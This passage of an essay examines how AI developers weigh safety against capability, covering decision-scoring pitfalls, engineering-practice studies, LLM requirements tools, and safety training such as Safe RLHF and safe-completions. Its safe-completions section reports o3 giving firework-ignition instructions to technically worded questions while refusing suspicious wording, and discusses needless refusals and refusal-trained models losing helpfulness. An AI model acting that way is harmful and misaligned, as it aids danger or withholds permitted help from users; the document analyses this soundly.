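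Scott and Antonsson are right, then, that engineers can avoid the theorem, but only if somebody chooses an exchange rate between values. An AI company can choose one and set the limits within which it applies. It should then present the rate as its own decision, because no formula produced it.

### Five points or three

Jacobs and colleagues show how a seemingly harmless choice of scale can change a result. In their example, a design team compares three concepts on four equally important criteria. The team first rates each concept on each criterion from 1 (inadequate) to 5 (excellent). It then scores them by rank instead, giving 3 points to the best concept on each criterion, 2 to the middle one and 1 to the worst.

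| Criterion | A, B, C on five points | A, B, C on three points |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4, 5, 2 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Safety | 5, 1, 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Controllability | 4, 5, 2 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Revenues | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Total | 14, 13, 11 | 8, 9, 7 |

Concept A wins on the five-point scale and concept B wins on the three-point scale. (These are not the language models of the same names.) On both scales, B scores three points more than A in total on yield, controllability and revenues. On safety, A leads by four points on the five-point scale but only two on the three-point scale, which cannot show that A is excellent and B inadequate. With the three-point scale, the team would therefore choose a design that it had rated inadequate for safety.

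Jacobs and colleagues blame the reversal on a breach of the independence condition, since a five-point ranking leaves room for two more concepts that could affect the result. They also note that both scales are at best ordinal, so adding the points is meaningless. The second explanation seems more useful here, because the winner can change even if nothing about any other concept does. Many risk assessments at AI companies use labels such as "low", "medium" and "high", and turning these into 1, 2 and 3 and adding them up carries the same risk.

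### A model nobody would release

Another kind of reversal can happen even when the measurements are exact. Suppose the company also has a discarded language model, D, that breaks a safety rule in 11% of tests and scores 75 on work tasks. B is better on both criteria, so nobody would release D. An analyst includes D in the comparison for completeness, keeps the weights at 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for task score, and again rescales each criterion from the worst model to the best.

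| Model | Safety | Task score | Total with D | Total without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.7 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| D | 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 | – |

Adding D makes B the winner instead of A, although neither A nor B has changed and the weights are the same. D widens the safety scale from 3 percentage points to 10. Because the weight on the whole scale is fixed, each percentage point is now worth 3 points of task score instead of 10. A's safety advantage over B therefore falls from the equivalent of 30 task points to 9, which is less than B's 20-point lead on tasks.

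Fixed scales prevent this. If the company decides in advance that a 4% violation rate scores 0 for safety and a 1% rate scores 1, and that task scores of 60 and 80 count as 0 and 1, D gets −2.33 for safety and a total of −1.1. The negative scores look strange but do no harm, and A, B and C keep their original totals. A fixed scale from 0 to 100 would also stop D from affecting the others, but B was already ahead of A on that scale, so someone still has to justify the scale's endpoints.

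The company could also reset its weights, as the Government Analysis Function's guide requires when the range of options changes. To keep each percentage point worth 10 task points, it would need weights of about 0.83 and 0.17. A would then score 0.83, and B and C would each score 0.75. A simpler safeguard is to record the exchange rate, because "10 task points per percentage point" means the same whichever models are compared.

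A manager who wanted to release B could add D on purpose. An outsider with the full table can check for this by deleting every option that another option dominates and recalculating the totals.

AI leaderboards have a similar weakness. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) discusses the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged across tasks. If violations and task score count as two equally important tasks, A, B and C all have a mean win rate of 0.5. Adding D raises B to 0.67 and leaves A and C at 0.5. The paper also considers comparing models in pairs by counting the tasks on which each does at least as well as the other. Other models can't affect that comparison, but the results can form a Condorcet cycle.

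*Better than Average* (2021) studied a common method that estimates each system's strength from its wins and losses against others. Under this method, adding a third system can in principle change the order of the first two, but a search of the paper's data found no such case when there were more than 10 test items. This is reassuring for a benchmark with thousands of questions, but less so for a release decision that combines two or five criteria.

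### The compromise that no weights select

Model C is Pareto-efficient, and a manager might like it as a compromise, but it never has the highest weighted sum among the original three models. If *w* is the weight on safety, A's total is *w*, B's is 1 − *w*, and C's is *w*/3 + (1 − *w*)/2. C beats A only if *w* is below about 0.43 and beats B only if *w* is above 0.6, so no weight lets it beat both.

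A graph of task score against violation rate shows why. The straight line from A to B passes through a task score of 73.3 at 3% violations. C scores only 70, so it lies below the line. If C scored 75, it would lie above the line and would win with safety weights between about 0.43 and 0.53.

Passing over C makes sense if the company could give half its users model A and the other half model B, because the average would be 2.5% violations and a task score of 70, which is better than C. But if everyone must get the same model, or if the people exposed to B's violations gain nothing from other people's use of A, that average is a weak reason to pass over C.

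Other rules can select C. One multiplies each model's shortfall from the best score on each criterion by that criterion's weight, then selects the model whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With a safety weight of 0.55, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.45 for A, 0.55 for B and about 0.37 for C, so this rule selects C, while a weighted sum with the same weights selects A. The results differ because the rules reflect different value judgments about whether a very good result on one criterion may make up for a very bad one on another, and the weights do not settle that question.

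### What sensitivity analysis can miss

Analysts can test the choice of rule as well as the weights. Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) simulated a medical institution's choice among ten AI diagnostic tools that differed in accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost. They ranked the tools by five methods under each of four sets of weights meant to reflect realistic settings. They then varied the weights to see how the rankings changed.

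| Method | How it ranks options |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Adds up the weighted scores |
| Analytic Hierarchy Process | Derives weights and scores from comparisons of two items at a time, then adds up |
| TOPSIS | Prefers options close to an imaginary best option and far from an imaginary worst one |
| VIKOR | Combines an option's total shortfall with its largest single shortfall |
| PROMETHEE | Compares options two at a time on each criterion and combines the results |

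If changing the weights changed which tool ranked first, doctors would know to discuss their priorities. If only a change of method did so, they would need to discuss whether high accuracy can make up for poor fairness. But simulated tools cannot show how often the choice of method would change real decisions, because the number of reversals depends on the data the researchers generate. Agreement among the five methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all five use the same criteria and scores.

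Some software now runs such checks automatically. *HugSelect* (2026), a tool for choosing among AI models, ranks them by a weighted sum and then varies the weights by 20% in each direction. For models A, B and C, the safety weight would go from 0.6 down to 0.48 and up to 0.72, with the rest going to task score. A and B tie at 0.5, so the check would show that a fairly small change of priorities favours B. A 15% check would go no lower than 0.51, and A would win throughout.

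With D in the table, the same check is misleading. On the rescaled scores, A overtakes B only when the safety weight exceeds about 0.77, so B wins at every weight from 0.48 to 0.72. The company could report that its choice of B was robust, although B leads only because the table includes D, a model that nobody would release. To discover this, the analyst would have to vary the list of models or the ends of the scales.

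An omitted criterion is harder to find. *Multi-Dimensional Model Integrity and Responsibility Assessment Index and Scoring Framework* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) combines explainability, fairness, robustness, privacy and sustainability into one score. Changing the weights on those five could not make the score account for a quality outside them, such as how easily staff can correct a wrong decision.

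Suppose that the company never measured needless refusals, and that A refuses 30% of harmless questions, B 10% and C 5%. If it adds this criterion with a weight of 0.3 and shrinks the other two weights in proportion, A scores 0.42, B 0.52 and C 0.58. C now wins, although no weights on the original two criteria could have made it win.

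## What studies of engineering practice show

The mathematics shows that somebody has to choose how much one value counts against another. To learn whether engineers choose better with a trade-off method than without one, researchers have to study people who use the methods.

A formal trade-off method could reveal conflicts that people would otherwise miss, improve their decisions, leave a record that others can use, or change what engineers build. Success at one doesn't guarantee the others, since a team could find and record twenty conflicts and still build what it had planned.

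### Whether reviews lead to better designs

In *Validating a model-driven software architecture evaluation and improvement method* (2015), González Huerta, Insfrán Pelozo and colleagues compared ATAM, the structured review of a software design, with their own method, QuaDAI (Quality-Driven Architecture Derivation and Improvement). They ran four controlled experiments with 92 computer science students from Spain and Italy. They designed QuaDAI for software product lines, which are families of related products that share a basic design. Engineers check whether the options built into the shared design can meet a particular product's quality goals, and change the design further if those options aren't enough.

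The researchers measured how effective and efficient the students were with each method. They asked the students how easy and useful they found it and whether they would use it. QuaDAI did better, and a meta-analysis of the four experiments confirmed the result. The researchers limited their conclusion to novices evaluating designs from a product line.

*Defining and validating a multimodel approach for product architecture derivation and improvement* reported that participants were more efficient with QuaDAI than with ATAM and found it easier. The group later gave the materials from the four experiments to sixteen working engineers, who also produced better designs with QuaDAI and found it more useful. But they were no more efficient with it and didn't find it easier, though a study of only sixteen people could easily have missed a modest difference.

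These experiments can help an engineer choose between two methods, but they had no group that worked without a method, so they can't show that either one beats an ordinary discussion. The researchers were also testing their own invention. Much of ATAM's value may come from bringing together users, managers and maintenance staff with different priorities, which is hard to reproduce with students.

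Experiments are uncommon in this field. In *Software Architecture Evaluation*, Ouhbi classified 60 publications from 1997 to 2017 on evaluating software designs. About 57% proposed a new approach, and 18% evaluated an existing one. About 43% contained no empirical test, 23% used case studies and 22% used experiments. Ouhbi put the 2000 report on ATAM by Kazman and colleagues in the group without an empirical test, even though it includes a battlefield example. These figures don't measure how well the methods work.

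A tenth of the publications were technical reports from the Software Engineering Institute, where ATAM originated, including a case study of ATAM on a family of avionics systems. Such a study can show that a review is feasible on a real project. It is much weaker evidence that the review improved the project, because nobody builds a second version without the review for comparison.

### Whether a result changes the decision

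There is more evidence about cost-benefit analysis, because governments have used it for decades and researchers can compare its results with politicians' decisions. *The Politics of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Mouter, 2019) reviews this research, most of which concerns roads and other transport projects. Broadly, the studies found that politicians' decisions had no statistically significant relation to the projects' estimated costs and benefits. Research on American regulation also found little evidence that cost-benefit analysis had a large overall effect.

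Cost-benefit analysis can still be useful before politicians get involved. One study found that cost-benefit results affected how officials at the Swedish Transport Administration ranked projects. Dutch civil servants use poor results to warn local governments not to expect national money, so many projects end before national ministers see them.

This filtering could hide much of the analysis's effect. Suppose officials analyse 100 road schemes, find that 50 are poor value, and drop 40 of those. Politicians then choose among the remaining 60, most of which are reasonable. The results of the analysis may barely predict which schemes the politicians pick, even though they already led officials to drop 40.

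Most of the Dutch politicians interviewed in one study couldn't name a case in which an analysis had turned them for or against a project. The interviews suggest that an analysis was most likely to influence them when they already supported a project but had no strong preference among its versions. If AI companies behave similarly, a trade-off table might influence which of two models a company releases, but not whether it releases one at all.

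Timing was one obstacle. A Dutch member of parliament said that her party's infrastructure specialists start seeking consensus five weeks before a debate, and the party discusses their proposal three weeks before the debate. An analysis published after that has little chance of changing anyone's position. An AI company would have the same problem if its safety results arrived after its executives had agreed on a launch.

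Some politicians also distrusted the analysis or rejected its assumptions, such as giving equal weight to everyone's gains and losses. In a Norwegian study, the most sceptical politicians seemed to understand the method as well as the others did, so better explanations would probably not have won them over.

The evidence on openness is mixed. Dutch politicians said that a poor cost-benefit result forced a project's supporters to explain more precisely why they still wanted it, as defenders of the method hope. But politicians also used favourable results to end debates, and effects without a price tended to drop out of the discussion. One Dutch civil servant said she used cost-benefit analysis as a "rational argument" for the "irrational wishes" of the executive she served, which is laundering as defined earlier.

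Mouter recommends that analysts repeat the calculation with different value judgments, so that politicians with different beliefs can see what follows from each. This would address the complaint about assumptions but would not help when an analysis arrives too late.

### How AI teams settle conflicts

Research on AI teams consists mostly of interviews, which show how developers deal with conflicts but not how well their choices turn out. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2023), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in early 2021. Participants read a summary of the Australian government's eight principles for AI and discussed the three or four most relevant to their work. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, privacy and security in 17, fairness in 10, and people's ability to challenge a system's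 decisions in 8.

Participants recognised that these principles can conflict. One called the conflict between privacy and usefulness "the real challenge that we are always dealing with". Removing personal details from data, for example, may make a model less accurate. Another said that finding who was responsible for a failure may require private information that the people involved don't want to share.

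Before any formal comparison, teams sometimes avoided a conflict instead of weighing it. One participant's team chose to work with data that raised no privacy concerns because sensitive data was so difficult to use. Restrictions on a customer's data could also stop a project altogether.

In some cases where two goals appeared to conflict, the same design served both. A genomics researcher described splitting data across several machines so that each one uses only part of a person's genome. This helps protect privacy, but the researcher's team did it because it was faster.

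The interviewees had all read the list of principles beforehand, so the interviews can't show how often developers think of these conflicts unprompted. CSIRO is also a public research agency and faces different pressures from a company racing to release a product.

For *Quality trade-offs in ML-enabled systems*, Indykov, Wohlrab and Strüber (2025) interviewed six people at four Swedish companies that build or maintain AI systems for clients and have machine-learning teams of about 10 to 30 people. The most common conflict was between saving resources and making a system reliable.

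| Conflict | What one of the companies did |
|---|---|
| Accuracy against staff time and computing | Brainstormed with the client and set a minimum acceptable accuracy |
| Reliability against cost | Used another firm's cloud model and kept a less accurate one as a backup |
| Accuracy against explainability | Followed the client, who rarely asked for explanations |
| Ease of maintenance against security, usability or explainability | Put the client's requirements first and budgeted for the extra maintenance |

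The companies used limits, redesign and simple priorities, but they didn't describe weighted scores, goal models or ATAM reviews. This approach may be sensible for small teams with a client who can answer questions, but it works less well when the client isn't the person at risk. For example, a landlord who buys a tenant-screening system may not care why it rejects someone, though the rejected tenant probably does.

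Informal methods can also miss a conflict. At one company, a team worked hard to make a speech recognition system more accurate when the client mainly needed it to be fast. An ATAM scenario that specified a response time might have exposed the mistake at the start. The company's remedy was to keep checking what its clients need.

None of the four companies listed safety as a separate priority, although one counted it as part of reliability. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a team behaves when making a model safer would make it less capable.

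### Finding more conflicts

Several research groups have built software to help teams notice conflicts earlier. *HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) presents a tool for designing systems that monitor people, such as one that tracks factory workers near robots. For each requirement, each stakeholder picks one of 56 values listed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz mapped these values so that compatible ones are close together and opposed ones far apart. The tool measures the distance between two people's choices and converts it to a "value conflict score" from 0 to 1.

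One example requirement is to track workers by GPS in dangerous areas. A worker chooses freedom, a manager chooses authority, and the product owner chooses a value related to keeping workers healthy. The worker and manager as a pair score 0.55, in the top quarter of possible scores, and the manager and product owner score about 0.27.

Pfister and colleagues call the score a naive baseline and warn that it doesn't measure whether a requirement is ethical. They intend it only to help people decide what to discuss first. A requirement with a high score may still be acceptable, and people can disagree about one that scores low. For example, the score would be 0 if two workers both chose freedom, even if one opposed tracking because she didn't want to be watched and the other supported it because it would let him enter areas that are now closed.

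The way the tool combines scores can also make an objection look less serious just because more people disagree with it. The tool colours each requirement a deeper red the higher the average score across all pairs of people. With one worker who chooses freedom and one manager who chooses authority, the average is 0.55. If three more managers join and also choose authority, there are ten pairs. Four of them score 0.55 and six score 0, so the average falls to 0.22 and the requirement appears in a paler red.

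Seventeen people, most of them at least partly researchers, tried the tool's language for writing requirements and looked at its display of conflicts. Sixteen thought it quite or extremely likely that the display would make conflicts easier to detect. These were opinions about a prototype, and the study did not measure whether people found more conflicts with the display than without it.

Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *QUARE*, counted conflicts, but used language models in place of people. Their system gives five copies of a model different instructions, so that each writes requirements for one concern: safety, efficiency, environmental impact, security and privacy, or ethics and legal compliance. The software flags pairs of requirements with similar meanings, and the model classifies each pair as a repetition or a conflict. The copies then exchange proposals and criticisms for up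 to three rounds to resolve the conflicts.

The researchers tested QUARE on short descriptions of five systems, including a self-driving car and a cash machine. They compared it with MARE, which divides the work by engineering task, and iReDev, which divides it by area of knowledge. QUARE found 3.2 times as many conflicts as MARE.

Part of that difference may come from QUARE writing more requirements, an average of 35.0 compared with 24.4 for MARE. Those averages give 595 and about 285 possible pairs, so QUARE had roughly twice as many chances to find a conflict. QUARE could also miss conflicts between requirements on different subjects. "Encrypt every message" and "brake within 50 milliseconds" have little in common as sentences, but they may compete for the same processor.

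No stakeholders checked whether the extra conflicts were real. The researchers also had to rebuild both competing systems from published descriptions, and they did not test for statistical significance. All three systems ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so current models might give quite different results.

The feasibility scores also depended heavily on the judge. A language model gave QUARE's requirements 4.97 out of 5 and MARE's 3.73. Two people who scored a sample without knowing which system had written it gave QUARE's 4.30 and MARE's 4.27. An engineer who saw only the language model's scores would think QUARE's requirements were much more feasible.

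### Why a high resolution rate can be a bad sign

QUARE resolved 25.0% of the conflicts it found, while MARE resolved 66.7%. MARE's advantage is less clear when the rates are converted to numbers of conflicts.

| System | Conflicts found for every 100 found by MARE | Share resolved | Resolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARE | 100 | 66.7% | 67 | 33 |
| QUARE | 320 | 25.0% | 80 | 240 |

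On these figures, QUARE resolved more conflicts than MARE, though its resolution rate was much lower. A system can achieve a high rate by finding only the easy conflicts. A team that records only one conflict and resolves it has a rate of 100%, even if it missed many others.

A high rate of conflict resolution can also mean that one goal is repeatedly overridden. Cheng and colleagues report that MARE resolves most of its conflicts by letting one priority override another. A conflict resolved this way no longer counts as unresolved, even though the overridden requirement may have been dropped.

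But a low resolution rate isn't necessarily a good sign, because QUARE's extra conflicts could be false alarms or its negotiation could be poor. QUARE logs unresolved conflicts for people to review, but it also settles them with a weighted sum that gives all five concerns equal weight unless someone changes the weights. Three-quarters of the conflicts could therefore be settled by default weights that nobody chose.

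Even a conflict that counts as resolved may involve a loss. QUARE's main example is a self-driving car that combines data from several sensors. The safety copy of the model allowed up to 500 milliseconds for this, to leave time for a thorough check. The efficiency copy set a limit of 30 milliseconds so that the car could plan its route in time. Finishing within 30 milliseconds would meet both limits, but it would not leave enough time for the thorough check.

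After three rounds, the copies settled on a fast process that finishes within 30 milliseconds in at least 99% of cases. When something looks wrong, a slower check runs in the background for up to 500 milliseconds, and the car keeps planning with the fast result until the check finishes. Cheng and colleagues say this satisfies both sides without sacrificing safety or efficiency.

The redesign is clever, but it gives up some safety. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 14 metres in half a second. When the sensors may be wrong, it could cover that distance using data that the system hasn't finished checking. This may be the best design available, since a car that stopped planning for half a second could be more dangerous. But recording the decision only as "consensus" hides the risk that somebody should have accepted.

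People can make a conflict disappear in a similar way. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues tested a goal model on a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. They translated the model into rules of the form "when this happens, do that" and used software to search for situations in which two rules clash.

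The software found a conflict over consent. One rule stopped outdoor tracking once the patient had switched from full to partial tracking, but another required outdoor tracking to continue once it had started. If the patient made the switch while outdoor tracking was under way, the system could not satisfy both rules.

The system's engineer then met with two requirements specialists to resolve the conflict. The engineer explained that turning off the sensors would defeat the system's main purpose. The group agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it. They also removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking after a patient changed the setting.

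The method revealed a conflict and led to a change in the specification, which is more than most of these studies show. It is less clear that the decision was good, because the group didn't include a patient, and someone who withdraws consent to tracking may object to the collection of the data, not just to having a name attached to it. Counting only resolved conflicts would hide these possible problems and make the case look like a complete success.

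A more useful report would show how many conflicts people confirmed as real and how many are still open. For each conflict marked as resolved, it would also list what the losing side gave up and who agreed to that.

### Leaving a record that others can use

Pfister and colleagues' tool doesn't yet keep this kind of record, though one person in their survey asked for a way to note that a team had accepted a conflict and why. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a second system, designed to produce such a record automatically. It replaces QUARE's weighted sum with a formal theory of argument that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995.

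The software treats each proposal, objection and revision as an argument, and notes which arguments attack which. An argument stands if other accepted arguments defeat everything that attacks it. The self-driving car example has six arguments:

1. The safety copy proposes a limit of 500 milliseconds.
2. The efficiency copy objects.
3. The safety copy offers a fast process and a slow one.
4. The efficiency copy objects that the slow process must not delay planning.
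5. The safety copy offers the final design.
6. The efficiency copy accepts it.

Nothing attacks arguments 5 and 6, so both stand. Argument 5 defeats 3 and 4, and argument 6 defeats 2. Only arguments 2 and 3 attack the original proposal, so it stands too. The software therefore accepts both the 500-millisecond proposal and the design that replaced it. A later step merges them and keeps the original proposal as the history of the final one. An auditor who read only the list of accepted arguments could wrongly conclude that all the original safety requests had been met.

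To test the records, three people outside the project rated how well the reasons for each requirement were explained, on a scale from 1 to 5. Across 21 requirements, ArgRE averaged 4.32, and a version without the formal arguments averaged 3.07. The comparison favored ArgRE, because the raters saw a diagram and a history of its argument but only the final requirements from the other version. The raters also agreed only weakly with each other.

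Tracing accepted requirements all the way back to the original proposal was harder, and possible for only 40.9% of them on average.

| System | Average number of attacks between arguments | Requirements with a complete history |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 3.0 | 71.9% |
| Cash machine | 7.0 | 53.0% |
| Library | 10.7 | 30.4% |
| Self-driving car | 12.0 | 19.0% |
| Attendance register | 13.3 | 30.2% |

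The histories were generally less complete where there was more disagreement, and least complete for the self-driving car, where an auditor would need them most. ArgRE's requirements also covered fewer of the applicable clauses in industry standards, 84.7% compared with 98.2% for the version without the formal arguments, because ArgRE's stricter rule rejected more requirements.

The theory doesn't remove the need for value judgments either. When the researchers added a round that let arguments attack each other in circles, a cautious rule accepted 9.6 arguments on average, while a more permissive one accepted 13.4. The permissive rule can leave several acceptable sets of arguments, and ArgRE then uses weights to choose among them. An auditor would still need to ask why, for the self-driving car, the researchers gave safety a weight of 0.3 and each of the other four concerns 0.175.

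Cheng and colleagues don't claim that the arguments their software generates represent the conflicts real people would have. A company could use such a system to prepare for a meeting with the people affected, but a record of an argument between copies of a language model isn't evidence that anyone consulted those people.

### Following a safety conflict to its outcome

Most of this research does not follow what happens after the analysis. *Evaluation of software architectures under uncertainty* (Sobhy, Bahsoon and colleagues, 2021) reviewed three decades of work on evaluating software designs. Rick Kazman, one of the developers of ATAM, co-wrote it. The review found that classical methods rely heavily on expert judgment before anyone builds the system, and that most methods have no explicit link between that evaluation and how the system later performs.

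Engineers can't learn whether their predictions were right unless they compare them with what happens in use. Reviewers might accept a design because they expect a backup to take over within 300 seconds. If nobody measures the actual delay, they may repeat a wrong estimate in the next review. An AI company has a similar problem if it accepts a 4% rate of rule-breaking in tests and never compares it with the rate in real use.

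Newer work on AI agents has the same gap. In *Regret Dominates Surprise*, Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) tested a goal model with preset safety limits, using simulations and recorded runs rather than agents in use.

None of these studies follows a conflict between safety and capability from the first analysis through the decision and the finished system to any resulting harm. A trial to test whether a trade-off method reduces harm would be hard to run. If 5% of AI releases led to a serious incident and a good method halved that rate, researchers would need about 900 releases with the method and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies release models that often.

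A smaller trial could still answer much of the question. Researchers could give twenty teams the same half-finished AI system, with several conflicts that experts had planted in its requirements. Ten teams would use a trade-off method and ten would work as they normally do. The researchers could count how many planted conflicts each team found, and ask outsiders to reconstruct each team's decisions from its records. They could also test the finished systems for safety and capability, and check whether each team had built what it said it would.

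## How training settles the conflict between safety and capability

Much of the trade-off between safety and capability in a language model happens during training, when software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to raise a score. If the score combines several goals, training is a trade-off method. The options are all the models the software could produce, and nobody compares them one by one.

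The usual technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers train a "reward model" to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. *One Model for All* (2026) notes that RLHF commits a model to a single "developer-chosen average preference". When annotators say only which answer is better overall, each decides how much harm to accept in exchange for helpfulness, and nobody records that decision.

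### A weight or a limit

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A detailed answer to someone who asks how to become a serial killer might rank first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers then trained a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harm. A positive cost means an answer is probably harmful, and a negative cost means it is probably harmless.

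Developers can combine the two scores with a weight or with a limit:

- **Weighted form:** maximise average reward − ν × average cost.
- **Limited form:** maximise average reward while keeping average cost at or below *d*.

In the weighted form, developers choose the weight ν before training. In the limited form they choose *d*, and the software works out a weight during training. Mathematicians call this moving weight a Lagrange multiplier and write it as λ. In the version that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out, the optimiser tries to raise reward − λ × (cost − *d*). Training repeats four steps:

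1. The model answers a batch of questions.
2. The software averages the cost of the answers.
3. If the average is above *d*, the software raises λ. If the average is below *d*, it lowers λ.
4. The optimiser adjusts the model, using the new λ.

In their third round of training, Dai and colleagues set the limit *d* at −3 and started λ at 1. Their rule multiplies λ by *e* to the power of 0.04 × λ × (average cost − *d*). The table below applies this rule to three invented batches.

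| Batch | Average cost | Compared with the limit of −3 | λ before | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 too high | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 too high | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| 3 | −3.5 | 0.5 to spare | 1.13 | 1.11 |

The multiplier λ sets how many more units of reward an answer needs to justify one more unit of cost, the measure of harm. If one answer scores a point higher than another for reward, the reward model predicts that people will find it more helpful about 73% of the time. At a λ of 1.13, an answer with an extra unit of cost must be helpful enough that people would find it more helpful than the alternative about 76% of the time. λ can also be converted into the weights used in earlier examples, so a λ of 1.5 is equivalent to a weight of 0.6 on safety and 0.4 on helpfulness.

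Choosing a limit therefore also sets a weight on safety relative to task performance, even if nobody chooses that weight directly. Suppose a company can split requests between model A, which has a 1% violation rate and a task score of 60, and model B, which has a 4% violation rate and a task score of 80. If the company limits average violations to 3%, the best mixture sends a third of requests to A and two-thirds to B, for an average task score of 73.3. Loosening the limit by one percentage point would raise the score by 6.7 points, so the limit implies a weight of 6.7 points of task score per percentage point of violations. With a limit of 5%, the weight would be zero, because the company could already use B for every request.

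A limit on the average cost can also allow some very harmful answers. If nine answers each have a cost of −5 and a tenth, very harmful answer has a cost of 12, the average is −3.3, which meets a limit of −3. Dai and colleagues first stated their goal as keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero, but switched to limiting the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every answer is safe.

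The researchers applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on their test questions fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the answers as more helpful. The researchers then used GPT-4 to compare the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more favoured one goal at the other's expense. Weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the multiplier, but the researchers tried none between 2 and 5. In a simple enough problem, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value would give the same result, so the multiplier's advantage may lie mainly in finding a suitable weight and adjusting it as the model changes.

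### Later methods

Several later methods address the weakness of a limit on average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two of them. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD (2026) sets a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

Other papers deal with instability. The model and the multiplier λ keep reacting to each other, so λ can overshoot and swing back. A company releases the model from the last training step, which may come at a bad point in the swing. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) changes how both are updated so that the final model is more stable. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead uses a fixed penalty, but somebody has to choose its size.

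Researchers have also applied the approach to new settings. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same rule for λ in models that handle images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* applies the trade-off while the model is answering, so developers can change the balance without retraining the model. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) maximises one main goal and sets adjustable minimums for the others.

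Developers can also postpone the choice by producing a range of balances. *One Model for All* trains a single model whose behaviour changes with the priorities it receives, and *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes methods that let users set the weights after training. Letting users choose the balance suits a trade-off between short and detailed answers better than one involving safety, where people other than the user may bear the risk.

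*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) explains that if every goal has a weight above zero, the best model for those weights is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no goal can improve without another getting worse. If safety has a weight of zero, training may miss safety improvements that would not reduce performance on any other goal. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) prove that their method reaches a Pareto-efficient point. But many such points exist, including some very unsafe ones, so developers still have to choose among them.

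### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

OpenAI changed how it combines safety and capability when it trained GPT-5. It had taught earlier models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this could go wrong in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The o3 model gave full instructions for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the question sounded technical, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious.

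The newer method, safe-completion training, bases the reward on the answer. One reward model scores the answer's safety and another scores its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the optimiser maximises the product of the two scores. An answer can also earn points for helpfulness by explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer alternative. The scores below are invented to compare this rule with an equally weighted sum.

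| Answer to a risky question | Helpfulness | Safety | Equally weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| General advice without dangerous details | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Detailed advice with a minor violation | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

When the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation, and a model gains little from refusing everything. But the last row shows that a minor violation can still increase the reward. Yuan and colleagues say they aim to maximise helpfulness while strictly following the safety policy. Whether training achieves that depends on how much the safety model lowers the scores of borderline answers.

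Some of the conflict also eased because OpenAI changed what it counted as unsafe. Its old policy required models to refuse what looked like requests for advice on wrongdoing. The test is now whether an answer would make harm materially easier, so a model may, for example, give a broad overview of common car theft methods.

To test the training method separately from other improvements, the researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They compared the versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On requests that could serve either good or bad purposes, the safe-completion version was safer and slightly more helpful. On malicious requests, it was about as safe as the other version, and its safe answers scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit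 activities.

OpenAI's policy guided both the training and the automatic grading, so ratings from human reviewers who had not seen the policy are a useful check. The reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's answer more helpful in 30%. This is good evidence that the old method gave up helpfulness without gaining safety.

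### What safety training costs

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the capability, speed or money lost by making a model safer. *SAVeR²* (2026) formally defines this tax for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The tax is the fall in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it, or zero if performance does not fall.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured a large trade-off between safety and capability. They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 safety examples. Of the two datasets they used, DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short fixed thought and a refusal, and SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning. They then tested the model on three sets of mathematics and science questions and on 1,000 harmful questions.

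| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
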